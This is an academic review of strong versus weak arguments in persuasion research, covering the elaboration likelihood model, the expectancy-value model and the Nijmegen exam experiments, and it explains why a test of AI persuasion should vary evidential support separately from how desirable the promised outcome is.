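# Desirability and Likelihood in Strong and Weak Arguments: What a Test of AI Persuasion Should Vary

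## Two ways for an argument to be strong

In persuasion research, argument quality is the difference between the "strong" and "weak" arguments that experimenters write for the same conclusion. Experimenters give one group strong arguments for a proposal and another group weak ones, then compare how much each group favors it. Psychologists have done this since the late 1970s, mostly to find out how carefully people were reading. The method could also be used to study persuasion by artificial intelligence (AI). If people who talk to a chatbot change their minds more when its arguments are better, they would seem to be responding to reasons and not just to fluent prose or a confident tone.

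Whether that inference holds depends on what makes the better arguments better. Most arguments in these experiments recommend an action because of a result it would have, such as a new exam raising graduates' salaries or a bus lane shortening journeys. Such an argument can be weak because the reader does not much value the result or because the reader sees little reason to expect it.

### The elaboration likelihood model

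Experiments use strong and weak arguments largely because of the elaboration likelihood model (ELM), a theory by the social psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo. As Petty and Cacioppo (1986) explain in *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion*, persuasion research had produced many conflicting findings. An expert speaker, for example, increased persuasion in some studies, made no difference in others and reduced it in still others. Petty and Cacioppo proposed that the effect of such a variable depends on how much thinking the audience does.

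Petty and Cacioppo call this thinking "elaboration", which means relating the arguments in a message to what one already knows about the issue and judging the proposal on that basis. The amount of elaboration varies along a continuum, but they describe its two ends as separate routes to persuasion. People on the central route weigh the merits of the arguments. People on the peripheral route instead rely on a cue, such as the speaker's expertise or good looks, or the number of arguments. Petty and Cacioppo compare two students taking a multiple-choice test. One has studied and checks each answer against what he remembers. The other hasn't studied and uses rules such as "a" seldom being correct. The second student may also be thinking hard, but not about the subject of the test.

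A person needs both motivation and ability to take the central route. Being distracted or knowing little about the topic reduces ability. Motivation rises the more a person enjoys thinking in general, which psychologists call need for cognition, and the more the issue affects them personally, which is called involvement. Experimenters can change involvement with a line or two of text. *A Normative And Empirical Approach To Petty And Cacioppo's 'Strong' And 'Weak' Arguments* (Van Enschot-van Dijk, Hustinx and Hoeken, 2002) used one version of a text that said a new oral exam would be introduced at the participants' own university the following year, and another that said it would be introduced at a different university in about ten years.

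According to Petty and Cacioppo, the route matters because attitudes that people form by weighing arguments should last longer, hold up better against counterarguments and predict behavior better than attitudes that rest on a cue.

Experimenters cannot observe elaboration directly, however, so they compare how people respond to strong and weak arguments. Only a reader who pays attention to the arguments will notice whether they are any good. As Sorm (2010) explains in *The good, the bad and the persuasive*, researchers therefore take a gap between the strong-argument and weak-argument groups as a sign of careful reading, and the absence of a gap as a sign of skimming. In a well-known example, Petty, Cacioppo and Schumann (1983), in *Central and Peripheral Routes to Advertising Effectiveness*, showed undergraduates a magazine advertisement with strong or weak arguments, endorsed by either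 sports celebrities or average citizens. Argument quality made more difference to students with high involvement in the product, and the choice of endorser made more difference to those with low involvement.

Sorm describes how Petty and Cacioppo established whether an argument was strong. They first wrote arguments that seemed strong or weak to them, and had participants rate how persuasive each one was. Other participants then read whole messages and wrote down their thoughts. A message counted as strong if careful readers had mostly favorable thoughts about it, and as weak if they had mostly unfavorable ones.

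This defines strong arguments by their results, which creates a problem that the communication scholar Daniel O'Keefe describes in a passage quoted by Van Enschot-van Dijk and colleagues. If "strong" arguments failed to persuade careful readers, researchers would conclude that the arguments weren't strong, not that the theory was wrong. The finding that careful readers are more persuaded by strong arguments is then true by definition. This may not matter much for detecting attention, because a pair of messages can distinguish careful readers from skimmers even if nobody knows why the weak one is weak. Areni (2003), in *The Effects of Structural and Grammatical Variables on Persuasion*, accordingly describes argument quality in this research as more an expedient tool than a meaningful concept. It becomes a problem when researchers want to use that tool to find out what people are responding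 to.

A person who reads carefully, on what the ELM calls the central route, is not necessarily weighing evidence either. Petty and Cacioppo count as an "argument" any information that helps a person judge something by the qualities that matter to that person. They discuss coffee advertisements that Snyder and DeBono tested in 1985, one evoking a cozy evening for two and the other listing the flavors in the blend. People who care a lot about the impression they make were willing to pay more for products advertised in the first way, and other people for products advertised in the second. Petty and Cacioppo place both groups on the central route. They also allow for biased elaboration, in which a person thinks hard but mainly produces thoughts that favor one side.

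### An argument with two premises

Argumentation theorists have a more exact description of the arguments in question. An argument from consequences, also called a pragmatic argument, supports an action by its good results or opposes it by its bad ones. Sorm gives the scheme in the form that the Dutch scholar Peter Jan Schellens proposed in 1985:

> Action A leads to B.
> B is desirable.
> Therefore, A is desirable.

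In the negative version, B is undesirable, and so is the action. The philosopher Douglas Walton combines the two premises into one ("if A, then good consequences will occur"), but that premise still contains both parts. The form is also very common outside the laboratory. *The Argumentative Structure Of Some Persuasive Appeal Variations* (O'Keefe, 2010) cites a study of 20 public information brochures, all of which contained arguments from consequences, while only six appealed to an authority.

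A reader can accept one premise and reject the other. A student may be sure that a graduation exam would raise enrollment but not care about enrollment. The same student may care very much about starting salaries but doubt that an exam would raise them.

Each premise can also have its own supporting arguments. Someone who wants to show that the exam leads to higher salaries can cite an economist who has studied the matter, explain that students facing an exam learn more and that employers pay for what they know, or point to a university where salaries rose after it introduced an exam. Sorm calls these the arguments from authority, from cause to effect and from example, and studies them because each can support a claim of the form "A leads to B".

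The desirability premise can also be defended, though it often seems not to need it, since hardly anyone has to argue that a higher salary is good. *Arguing about desirable consequences* (Hoeken, Timmers and Schellens, 2012) tested claims about desirability that were supported by an analogy, an authority or further consequences. For example, someone might argue that a higher salary is good because it would let graduates repay their loans sooner, which is a second argument from consequences supporting a premise of the first.

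Theorists have drawn up critical questions for testing such an argument. The main ones are whether the action leads to the result and whether the result is desirable. Sorm also lists whether the action is feasible and whether it has other consequences worth considering.

### Likelihood times desirability

Psychologists arrived at the same two parts from another direction. In the expectancy-value model, a person's attitude toward an action is a sum over the consequences that the person has in mind:

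attitude = Σ bᵢeᵢ = b₁e₁ + b₂e₂ + …

Here b is the person's belief about how likely the action is to bring a given consequence, and e is the person's evaluation of that consequence. Schulze (2003) traces the multiplication to the psychologist Martin Fishbein's 1963 work. Fishbein and Icek Ajzen built it into their theory of attitudes in the 1970s. Researchers usually measure both with rating scales. In *Understanding Support for European Integration Across Generations* (2020), participants rated how likely a vote for integration was to produce each of six outcomes, including a loss of national identity, and how good or bad each would be. The researchers multiplied each pair of ratings and added up the products.

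Suppose that b runs from 0 (no chance) to 1 (certain) and e from −3 (very bad) to +3 (very good). In an invented example, a student reads that a graduation exam would raise starting salaries. The student finds the evidence fairly good, so b is 0.6, and wants the money, so e is +3. The argument contributes 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 to the student's attitude toward the exam.

The writer can weaken the argument in two ways. One is to keep the evidence but replace the salaries with something the student finds only mildly attractive. Then e drops to +1, and the contribution is 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. The other is to keep the salaries but remove most of the reasons for believing in them. If b drops to 0.2, the contribution is 0.2 × 3 = 0.6. An experimenter who measured only the student's attitude would see the same fall from 1.8 to 0.6 in both cases, and could not tell which premise the writer had weakened.

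Because the two quantities multiply, the effect of better support depends on how desirable the outcome is. Raising b from 0.2 to 0.6 adds 1.2 points when the outcome is worth +3, but only 0.4 when it is worth +1. If the student rates the outcome at −2, the same increase lowers the contribution from −0.4 to −1.2, because the student has become surer that something bad will happen. An argument that cites such an outcome supports the other side. Hoeken, Hornikx and Linders (2020), in *The Importance and Use of Normative Criteria to Manipulate Argument Quality*, examined weak arguments from published studies and found that some cited consequences that were irrelevant to the participants, or even undesirable.

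Results based on such products can change with how researchers score the answers, a problem that *Factors underlying Dutch farmers' intentions to adapt their agronomic management* (2020) discusses as the "expectancy-value muddle". If researchers score the evaluations in the example from 1 to 7 instead of from −3 to +3, the three versions come out at 4.2, 3.0 and 1.4. The two spoiled arguments no longer tie, although nothing about the student has changed. The tie at 0.6 therefore doesn't measure how much each defect weakens the argument, but it does show that two different defects can produce the same attitude score.

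### Support in the text, likelihood in the reader

The quantity b is a reader's judgment, but an experimenter can only change the wording of a message. Evidential support is the grounds a message gives for expecting the consequence, such as data, sources, examples or a mechanism. Likelihood is how probable the reader thinks the consequence is. Desirability is also the reader's judgment, as the coffee advertisements showed.

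The amount of support an argument gives for a consequence can easily differ from how likely readers think the consequence is. More evidence may barely change the estimate of a reader who already expects the consequence, and a reader who distrusts the source may discount all the evidence it offers. Some claims need no evidence because readers supply it from experience (locking a bicycle makes theft less likely). O'Keefe mentions that a writer can also say a consequence will "certainly", "probably" or "possibly" occur, which changes how likely the writer makes it sound without adding any grounds for it. Information density, the number of checkable factual claims that an AI makes in a message or conversation, is likewise a property of the text. A message can contain many accurate facts that give no reason to think the action would lead to its supposed result.

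For this reason experimenters add a manipulation check, which measures whether participants noticed the difference built into the materials. Here it would mean asking readers how likely they think the consequence is and, separately, how good it would be. Both questions are needed because a change meant to affect one judgment can also affect the other. Hornikx, Weerman and Hoeken (2022), in *An exploratory test of an intuitive evaluation method of perceived argument strength*, varied the evidence for a subsidy on eco-friendly washing machines by crediting it either to a committee of the European Parliament or to the manufacturer Miele. The promised saving on water bills stayed the same. For a policy on child abuse, they wrote that early detection cuts the chance of long-term damage by either 83% or 7%. They meant this as a difference in probability, but a reader could reasonably take it as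 a difference in how much good the policy does.

The field's vocabulary makes this harder to follow, especially the phrase "argument strength", which researchers use in different senses. Areni and Lutz (1988), in *The role of argument quality in the elaboration likelihood model*, drew on Fishbein and Ajzen to argue that argument quality in ELM studies mixes two components, which they called argument strength and argument valence. By "strength" they meant only likelihood. In *Argument quality and persuasion in the Elaboration Likelihood Model*, Hustinx, van Enschot and Hoeken treat argument strength as a property of the text that supports the probability of an effect. Hornikx and colleagues use the phrase for the audience's evaluation of the whole argument, including desirability, and use "argument quality" for the argument's intrinsic characteristics. "Likelihood" and "desirability" are safer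 terms because a reader who sees an effect of "argument strength" has to look up what the researchers changed.

### Testing whether an AI persuades through reasons

A reason-responsiveness test applies the old design to a new question. The researcher has an AI argue for a proposal, giving some participants better arguments and others worse ones, and keeps length, tone and everything else as similar as possible. If the better arguments persuade more, the researcher infers that the reasons account for at least some of the persuasion. If both versions persuade equally well, the researcher suspects that the effect comes from something they share, such as the AI's fluency or apparent expertise.

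Now suppose that the better arguments differ from the worse ones only in promising more. Imagine two readers of the salary argument. A careful reader sets likelihood at 0.6 when the support is good and at 0.2 when it is poor. A credulous reader sets it at 0.6 whatever the support. Using the invented numbers from before, the argument contributes this much to each reader's attitude:

| Version of the argument | Careful reader | Credulous reader |
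|---|---|---|
| Very attractive outcome, good support | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Mildly attractive outcome, good support | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Very attractive outcome, poor support | 0.6 | 1.8 |

A test that compares the first row with the second gives a gap of 1.2 for both readers. It would therefore rate the credulous reader as perfectly responsive to reasons, even though that reader would believe any promise the AI made. Only a comparison between the first and third rows distinguishes the two readers.

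It would be wrong to conclude that a response to desirability is no response to reasons. That an action would bring a large benefit is a perfectly good reason to favor it, and someone who reacts differently to a large benefit and a small one has at least taken in what the message was about. But it costs a speaker nothing to promise more. If people grow more favorable whenever the promised outcome improves, and never mind whether anything backs the promise up, then an AI can move them as far as it likes by raising the offer. (Evidence can be false as well, and a careful reader with no means of checking it would still be taken in by an invented statistic. Varying support shows whether people use the evidence in front of them, which is less than showing that they end up with true beliefs.)

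How far this problem affects existing research depends on what its "strong" arguments were like. O'Keefe thinks there is good reason to suppose that the desirability of the promised outcomes was a key ingredient, perhaps the key one. The natural place to check is the arguments that many ELM experiments have used in favor of a university exam.

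## The university exam arguments and what made them strong

Petty and Cacioppo wrote about a proposed senior comprehensive exam, which undergraduates would take after completing their major and would have to pass to graduate. Their participants were undergraduates, so they had a stake in the proposal. Many other experimenters later reused the materials.

### Eighteen arguments for one exam

The materials contain eighteen short arguments, all in favor of the exam. Petty and Cacioppo classed nine as strong and the other nine as weak or very weak. *A Normative And Empirical Approach To Petty And Cacioppo's 'Strong' And 'Weak' Arguments* quotes the first strong argument in full. It describes a five-year study of the exam at Duke University by the National Scholarship Achievement Board. After Duke introduced the exam, its undergraduates' grade point average rose by 31%, while grades at comparable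 schools without an exam rose by only 8%. The argument's conclusion is that the exam seems to make students work harder and faculty teach better, and that other universities that adopt it could probably expect the same benefits.

Few students need a reason to want higher grades, so almost the whole text supports the other premise, that the exam would raise them. The comparison with other schools addresses the possibility that grades were rising everywhere, and the remark about harder work and better teaching explains how the exam could raise them. Faculty award the grades, though, and may still have become more generous. Also, on the usual four-point scale, an average that started above about 3.05 could not rise by 31%. But a student would have to read quite suspiciously to raise either objection.

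Another strong argument is that graduates would get higher starting salaries. One weak argument is that the exam would make students more anxious, and another is that it would bring more support from parents. In *The Argumentative Structure Of Some Persuasive Appeal Variations*, O'Keefe gives the further example that the university's enrollment would increase.

In 1981, Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman said that the two sets differed in their evidence. The strong arguments contained statistics and data, and the weak ones contained quotations, personal opinions and examples. But the arguments also promised students very different consequences, such as a higher salary or a more anxious final year. Someone who knew the experiments only from the 1981 description might think that only the evidence varied.

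### Sorting arguments by their effects

Petty and Cacioppo wrote the arguments by intuition, had people rate them, and then confirmed their choice by thought listing, in which readers write down their thoughts about a message. The readers or independent judges then mark each thought as favorable, unfavorable or neutral. It seems to matter little who does the marking, since Cacioppo, Harkins and Petty found in 1981 that readers and judges largely agreed.

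Researchers who count thoughts in this way learn whether people responded favorably to a message but not why. Suppose one student writes "Who cares about enrollment?" and another writes "Why would an exam bring in more students?" The first questions the desirability of the outcome and the second its likelihood, but both thoughts count as unfavorable, and the argument counts as weak either way. The persuasiveness ratings have the same limitation.

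When researchers select arguments by their effects, the strong and weak sets also tend to differ in whatever readers respond to. If raters cared a lot about the promised outcome and little about the evidence, they would give a good rating to an argument that promised high salaries on flimsy grounds, so the researchers would not keep it as a weak argument. The raters would give a poor rating to an argument that promised something dull or unpleasant, however good its evidence, and the researchers would put it in the weak set. The two sets would then differ mainly in desirability, even if nobody had planned it. Van Enschot-van Dijk and colleagues say that Petty and Cacioppo varied desirability unconsciously.

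### O'Keefe's objection and the reply

O'Keefe objects that this pretest makes the main finding about careful readers true by definition. In a 1990 textbook, O'Keefe wrote that reporting this finding is like saying that "Bachelors have been found to be unmarried."

The objection doesn't apply to the finding about involvement, that students respond more to argument quality when the exam is coming to their own university. The definition of a strong argument doesn't imply this, so the result could have been different. O'Keefe points out that researchers could explain away a failure here too, by saying that they hadn't changed how much people were thinking. But if involvement repeatedly failed to have this effect, they would have to give up the idea that it makes people think more.

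Petty and Duane Wegener explained in 1998 why ELM researchers had not studied what makes an argument strong. In a passage that *The Argumentative Structure Of Some Persuasive Appeal Variations* quotes, they described argument quality as "primarily" a "methodological tool" for testing whether some other variable increases or decreases scrutiny of the message.

This is a good defense of the experiments as tests of scrutiny, but it doesn't justify citing them as evidence that people respond to good reasons. In *Argumentation studies and dual-process models of persuasion*, O'Keefe concludes that nobody can yet say that normatively better arguments, meaning those that are better by some standard of reasoning whether or not they persuade anyone, are more persuasive. O'Keefe begins the essay by telling scholars of argumentation that they can take comfort from this research, because it shows that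 the better argument does sometimes sway people. The more cautious conclusion comes later, when O'Keefe takes up the definition of argument quality, a problem deliberately left aside until then. Petty and Cacioppo had already acknowledged that they "have ignored the specific qualities that render some arguments cogent and others specious."

O'Keefe still thinks the most plausible hypothesis is that the strong exam messages persuade because they are normatively better, and finds on reading them that they plainly are. Their evidence bears more closely on the conclusions, their sources have less to gain, and the benefits they promise are more desirable. But because the strong and weak messages differ in all these ways at once, an experimenter who uses them cannot tell which difference mattered. Careful readers may be good at spotting some of the weak messages' flaws and poor at spotting others.

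O'Keefe therefore separates two easily confused questions. One is why these particular messages persuaded people who were thinking carefully. The other is what makes an argument good, and whether arguments that are good in that sense persuade. If the exam messages worked mainly because students like money and dislike anxiety, their success would be of little help in answering the second question.

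### How students rated the arguments

Areni and Lutz made an early attempt to find out how Petty and Cacioppo's strong and weak arguments differed. They asked participants to judge the arguments separately on likelihood and desirability.

Van Enschot-van Dijk and colleagues report that Areni and Lutz's participants judged the consequences in the strong arguments to be more desirable than those in the weak ones, but saw no difference in likelihood. Areni and Lutz concluded that Petty and Cacioppo had manipulated only desirability. In their summary, Areni and Lutz say that earlier ELM studies confounded the two components, which might wrongly suggest that both varied together.

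O'Keefe's later paper, *The Argumentative Structure Of Some Persuasive Appeal Variations*, makes this plausible. O'Keefe compares an exam argument that promises better jobs and higher starting salaries with one that promises increased enrollment. Students presumably agree that the first outcome is more desirable, so it is unsurprising that the first argument works better on those who are paying attention. O'Keefe finds the same pattern in studies of audiences with different values. For example, American audiences respond better to an advertisement for a watch that will help them stand out, while Chinese audiences respond better to one for a watch that will help them fit in. O'Keefe thinks the persuasive advantage of more desirable consequences may be the best-supported generalization in persuasion research.

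That is good evidence that desirability matters, but it doesn't show how much likelihood matters by comparison. O'Keefe notes that researchers have studied variations in likelihood much less. A generalization about desirability could have the most support partly because researchers have varied desirability most often.

### An expert analysis of the same arguments

In the study by Van Enschot-van Dijk and colleagues, two judges, one of them a lecturer in argumentation, assessed the text of each of the eighteen arguments using a method that Schellens and Gerard Verhoeven published in 1994. The method sorts arguments into types and lists evaluation questions for each type. A judge identifies the types of reasoning in a passage and answers the matching questions. Each answer counts as favorable to the argument, unfavorable or neutral. Unlike Petty and Cacioppo's pretest, the method doesn't depend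 on whether the argument persuades anyone.

The judges treated the Duke argument as an argument from consequences. They found that its premise, that the exam leads to higher grades, rested on an explanation that students worked harder and faculty taught better. They saw no reason to doubt that grades rose, but they did not think harder work and better teaching were necessary for such a rise. They also thought other explanations were plausible, since students might, for instance, have stopped wasting time on irrelevant subjects. Even a strong argument could therefore get unfavorable answers to some of the judges' questions.

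The strong arguments received 89.66% favorable answers overall, compared with 71.41% for the weak ones. The researchers also separated questions about the link between the exam and its consequence from questions about the desirability of the consequence. The table gives the average percentages.

| Answers by the judges | Strong arguments | Weak arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Link to the consequence, favorable | 54.83% | 35.31% |
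| Link to the consequence, unfavorable | 2.99% | 14.58% |
| Desirability, favorable | 34.84% | 36.10% |
| Desirability, unfavorable | 0% | 10.73% |

The weak arguments received significantly more unfavorable answers on both subjects, so Van Enschot-van Dijk and colleagues concluded that the two sets differed in likelihood as well as desirability. In the terms defined earlier, the judges found a difference in evidential support on the first subject, because they were assessing the grounds in the text.

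The third row looks odd because the weak arguments got about as many favorable answers on desirability as the strong ones. This seems to result from how the researchers calculated the percentages. For the weak arguments, the two favorable figures add up to the overall 71.41%, so each must be a share of all the answers about an argument, whether on desirability or likelihood. About 47% of the answers for weak arguments were about desirability, compared with only 35% for strong ones, which made the weak arguments' favorable share higher than one would expect.

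Looking at each subject separately and leaving out the neutral answers gives a fairer comparison. Of the remaining answers about the link to the consequence, about 5% were unfavorable for strong arguments and 29% for weak ones. For desirability, the figures were 0% and about 23%. These percentages are approximate because they come from averages, but the gap is almost the same size on both subjects. By this measure, the weak arguments were about as lacking in support as in desirability.

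Counting unfavorable answers is a rough measure, however, because a trivial flaw counts as much as a serious one. Harder work is not strictly necessary for better grades, but this hardly weakens the Duke argument. A switch to easier courses at Duke in the same years would weaken it badly. The judges also had to answer the desirability questions on behalf of students, although desirability depends on the audience. The ratings by Areni and Lutz's participants are therefore better evidence of desirability. The judges' answers show that the support differed too.

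### Whether both results can be right

Van Enschot-van Dijk and colleagues reconcile the two findings by suggesting that the weak arguments did have poorer support but that Areni and Lutz's participants didn't notice. Areni and Lutz had already proposed that readers might miss poor support because judging likelihood means thinking about probability and whether the reasoning holds together, which takes more effort than deciding whether a result would be nice to have.

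The judges assessed the text and the participants reported their own beliefs, so there is no contradiction. O'Keefe also mentions a finding that makes the suggestion more plausible. Even when people think carefully, they tend to give a single example too much weight compared with a statistical summary of many cases. By Petty and Cacioppo's own account, the weak arguments used examples where the strong ones used statistics, so the examples may well have satisfied readers too easily.

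But the participants could have noticed the poor support and still given the same likelihood ratings. The strong and weak arguments make different claims, and some claims need less support than others. A student can believe without seeing any data that a compulsory exam would make people anxious, but it is much less obvious that an exam would raise starting salaries.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that before reading the arguments a student puts the chance of higher salaries at 0.3 and the chance of more parental support at 0.7. Good statistics raise the first figure to 0.7, and a weak quotation leaves the second at 0.7. If researchers ask only after the student has read both arguments, they get 0.7 for each and find no difference in likelihood. Yet the student has responded to the evidence as a careful reader should, by changing an estimate only when the evidence was good.

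Areni and Lutz's result fits either account, and it could also mean that their ratings were not sensitive enough to pick up a real difference. The exam materials can't show which explanation is right, because the promised consequence changes along with the support. To find out whether readers notice poor support, researchers have to attach good and poor support to the same consequence, as the Nijmegen group did in its experiments.

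The choice between these accounts affects what one can conclude from the original ELM experiments. If the two sets of arguments seemed equally likely to readers, then under the expectancy-value model the difference in their effects must come from desirability. The evidence could still have been necessary for most of that difference. Say that a student values higher salaries at +3 and more parental support at +1, and after reading the arguments gives both outcomes a likelihood of 0.7. The salary argument then contributes 0.7 × 3 = 2.1 to the student's attitude and the parental argument 0.7 × 1 = 0.7, a gap of 1.4 that is due entirely to desirability. If the salary argument had no statistics and the student therefore gave higher salaries a likelihood of only 0.3, it would contribute 0.3 × 3 = 0.9, and the gap would shrink to 0.2.

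Removing the statistics would not have affected a student who failed to notice the quality of the support. Areni and Lutz's ratings would look the same for both students.

### Weak arguments that count against the exam

The claim that the exam would make students anxious is also a problem in an argument for the exam, because most students would take it as a reason to oppose the exam. Hoeken and colleagues analyzed published weak arguments and found some that named irrelevant or undesirable consequences. They point out that the arguments with undesirable consequences essentially functioned as counterarguments. Other weak arguments named consequences that were merely less favorable than those in the strong arguments.

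If likelihood stays at 0.7, a consequence worth +3 to the student contributes 2.1, one worth +1 contributes 0.7, and an irrelevant one contributes nothing. If the student rates more anxiety at −2, that argument contributes −1.4. The gap between it and the salary argument, which contributes 2.1, is 3.5 points, but 1.4 of those points come from the weak message turning the student against the exam.

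The experimenter could detect this by including a group that reads no arguments. Without such a group, a large gap may look like proof that strong arguments are very persuasive, when much of it comes from weak arguments reducing support for the exam. Weak arguments that reduce support also make it harder to say what careful readers are distinguishing. A student who favors the exam after reading about salaries and opposes it after reading about anxiety has distinguished a reason for the exam from a reason against it. That takes some attention, but it is much easier than distinguishing a well-supported claim from a poorly supported one. An AI that argued for a policy by listing its drawbacks would fail to persuade almost anyone who was paying attention, including people who would believe anything else it told them.

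Hoeken and colleagues attribute the practice to researchers' reliance on pretests. Thought listing cannot screen out counterarguments, because an argument that turns people against the proposal produces the unfavorable thoughts that qualify it as weak. Hoeken and colleagues recommend normative criteria instead, and give guidelines for using them to write arguments of different quality. A researcher can then decide beforehand what will be wrong with the weak version. For instance, both versions of the salary argument could promise the same salaries, while the weak version gives worse reasons for expecting them.

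## The Nijmegen experiments: varying support alone, then both dimensions

At the University of Nijmegen, Renske van Enschot-van Dijk, Lettica Hustinx and Hans Hoeken ran two experiments in which the same promised consequence came with either good or poor support. In one, with 60 students, they varied only the support. In the other, with 120 students, they also varied how desirable the consequences were. Support had no significant effect on attitudes in either experiment, but desirability did in the larger one.

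The experiments were small, and the larger one had features that would hide an effect of support even if readers were paying close attention to it. They are therefore weak evidence that people respond to what an argument promises and hardly at all to the grounds it gives. If it were true, that conclusion would be bad news for anyone who hopes that people can tell a well-supported claim by an AI from a poorly supported one.

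### Weaker support for the same three benefits

*A Normative And Empirical Approach* (2002) reports the expert analysis of the eighteen exam arguments in its first half and the 60-student experiment in its second. For the experiment, the researchers wrote a text arguing that an oral exam for graduates would raise grades by 34%, improve teaching and increase starting salaries. They took these benefits from Petty and Cacioppo's strong arguments and removed some of the flaws their analysis had found. They then made a weak version by undermining one piece of support for each benefit.

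For grades, they added a sentence saying that tutorials had replaced all lectures at the same university in the same period. A careful reader should realize that the tutorials, not the exam, may have raised the grades. For teaching, the strong version cited the Ministry of Education, while the weak version cited a teacher at Ghent University, who was vouching for an improvement in their own work. For salaries, the strong version gave the universities of Brussels and Leuven as examples, while the weak version gave only a hotel and catering school in Brussels, which isn't a university. The researchers ran several pilots to check whether readers noticed these flaws, and adjusted the texts where necessary.

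Half of the students read that the exam was coming to their own university, and the other half read that it was coming to Leiden. This made four versions with 15 readers each. After reading, the students listed their thoughts for about three minutes and rated the exam on four five-point scales, such as "bad" to "good".

Students who read the strong version did not have significantly more favorable attitudes than those who read the weak version, even when the exam was coming to their own university. The F values for support, for involvement and for the combination of the two were all below 1, which means the groups differed less than chance alone would be expected to produce. The strong version didn't lead to more positive thoughts or fewer negative ones either. Of the 302 thoughts that students wrote down, 2 mentioned the flaws. Only half of the students had read a version with planted flaws,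 but 2 is very few even out of about 150 thoughts.

Van Enschot-van Dijk and colleagues conclude that people don't notice such flaws, rather than noticing them and not caring. They find this notable because they thought the flaws were easy to spot. They also acknowledge that the students may have lacked the motivation or ability to find them.

The students' written thoughts are weaker evidence than they seem, because a student who believes that the exam would raise grades has no particular reason to write that down, and one who silently dismisses the hotel school may still write about dreading the exam. The researchers did not ask the students how likely they thought the benefits were, so the pilots are the only check that the weak version made the benefits seem less likely. The researchers also spoiled only one piece of support per benefit, so the weak version kept any other support.

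Moving the exam to Leiden may have changed more than how closely students read. Students who thought the exam was for Leiden wrote more positive thoughts about it. The researchers suggest that those who would have to take the exam themselves found it less desirable. Some of these students did rate it as sensible and good but also unwanted and unpleasant.

### Crossing desirability with support

Van Enschot-van Dijk and colleagues recommended an experiment that would vary desirability and keep support constant. Hustinx, van Enschot and Hoeken (2006) varied both, along with involvement. They gave 120 first-year students an article about a new oral exam for the bachelor's degree and told them the article would appear in the next issue of the university newspaper. The exam would be introduced either in Nijmegen the next year or in Groningen ten years later, depending on the version of the article.

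| Attractive outcome | Unattractive outcome | Good support | Poor support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher grades | More fear of failure | Figures from a large study | One student's testimony |
| Better teaching | Lectures that last 15 minutes longer | A large survey | One teacher's account |
| Higher starting salaries | More frequent job changes | Results from six other universities | Results from one vocational college |

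Each article contained three attractive outcomes or three unattractive ones, and its support was either all good or all poor. With two levels of involvement, this made eight versions, each with 15 readers. The printed example combines attractive outcomes with poor support. In it, a student named Anke Person thinks she owes her honors degree to the exam, and a lecturer in Stockholm reports that students have rated him more highly since the exam was introduced. The article also cites starting salaries at a teacher-training college in Stockholm, which are 17% lower than those of university graduates who took the exam. That difference could easily be due to the university degree.

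The researchers had first shown the strong and weak arguments side by side to 20 other students, who were good at telling which was which. They then improved the materials.

The table gives the average attitude toward the exam in each group, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Outcomes and involvement | Good support | Poor support |
|---|---|---|
| Attractive, low involvement | 4.36 | 3.68 |
| Attractive, high involvement | 4.00 | 3.83 |
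| Unattractive, low involvement | 3.83 | 3.33 |
| Unattractive, high involvement | 3.33 | 3.55 |

Students who read about attractive outcomes averaged 3.96 and those who read about unattractive ones averaged 3.51, a significant difference. Students who read good support averaged 3.87 and those who read poor support averaged 3.60, a difference that was not significant (p = .18). If support had no effect, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large 18% of the time.

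The students' thoughts supported the same conclusion. The researchers counted 123 thoughts about the desirability of the outcomes and only 22 about their likelihood. Most students disliked the exam whatever they had read. The students wrote 138 negative thoughts and 50 positive ones, and only one of the eight groups scored above the midpoint of the attitude scale.

Involvement did not significantly change the effect of either desirability or support, although the ELM predicts that strong arguments help more when readers are highly involved. Good support raised attitudes by about 0.6 points among students with low involvement and not at all among those with high involvement, which is the opposite of what the ELM predicts (p = .15 for the difference). Yet highly involved students wrote 15 of the 22 thoughts about likelihood. With numbers this small, both patterns could be due to chance.

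The experiment was also a weak test of the ELM's prediction because the "highly involved" students weren't very involved. They rated their involvement at 2.57 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.30 in the other group.

### Readers who noticed when someone asked

After measuring attitudes, Hustinx and colleagues asked the students to rate how desirable and how likely each outcome was, on scales from 1 to 5. The attractive outcomes averaged 4.15 for desirability and the unattractive ones 2.07, so varying desirability had worked. But the students rated outcomes with good support 2.63 for likelihood on average, and outcomes with poor support 2.89. This difference was not significant and was in the wrong direction.

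Either the good support wasn't better or the students hadn't noticed that it was. The researchers also suspected that the question about likelihood was harder than the one about desirability. Anyone can say how desirable higher grades are without having read the article, but to say how likely the exam is to raise grades, a student would have to remember that the article mentioned a large study.

They therefore repeated the experiment with 120 first-year students and the same eight versions. This time they interrupted the article when it reached the arguments and asked the students to rate the desirability and likelihood of each one. The students now rated outcomes with good support 2.91 for likelihood and outcomes with poor support 2.55, a significant difference. The desirability ratings were almost the same as before, at 4.15 and 2.04.

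Hustinx and colleagues conclude that the support did differ in quality and that readers can see this when they are in a position to judge it. In an English account of the work, they say that this aspect of an argument is "more hidden from the eye of the observer." They explain the results by the ELM's requirement that readers be able, as well as motivated, to weigh an argument. The surrounding text may distract readers from the support, and likelihood may be harder to judge than desirability.

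They support the second explanation with the study of 20 public information brochures, whose writers argued for the likelihood of an outcome more often than for its desirability. But this could as easily count against the idea that readers give little attention to likelihood. Brochure writers presumably argue for likelihood so often because they expect readers to need convincing.

In the follow-up, students rated poorly supported outcomes as less likely when asked on the spot. But the follow-up did not measure attitudes, so it can't show whether those students would then have thought less of the exam. That would be the most useful result to have, because the main experiment measured attitudes in readers who seem not to have noticed the difference in support.

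### How small an effect the experiments could detect

None of the calculations from here on come from the Nijmegen researchers, although they use the figures that the researchers published.

An experiment's power is its chance of producing a significant result if there really is an effect. Researchers usually aim for 80%. A post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2018), explains that 80% power requires a true effect of 2.8 standard errors, where the standard error is the typical amount by which chance throws off an estimate. An estimate has to be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero to count as significant, and the other 0.84 lowers the chance of missing that threshold to one in five.

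With n people in each of two groups, the standard error of the difference between them is √(2/n) standard deviations. This gives a simple rule:

smallest effect detectable with 80% power ≈ 2.8 × √(2/n) standard deviations

The 60-student experiment had 30 people reading each level of support, so it could reliably detect an effect of about 0.7 standard deviations. The 120-student experiment had 60 people per level and could reliably detect an effect of about 0.5. But the smaller experiment's main question was about highly involved readers, and only 15 of them read each version. Reliably detecting an effect in that group would have required a difference of a full standard deviation.

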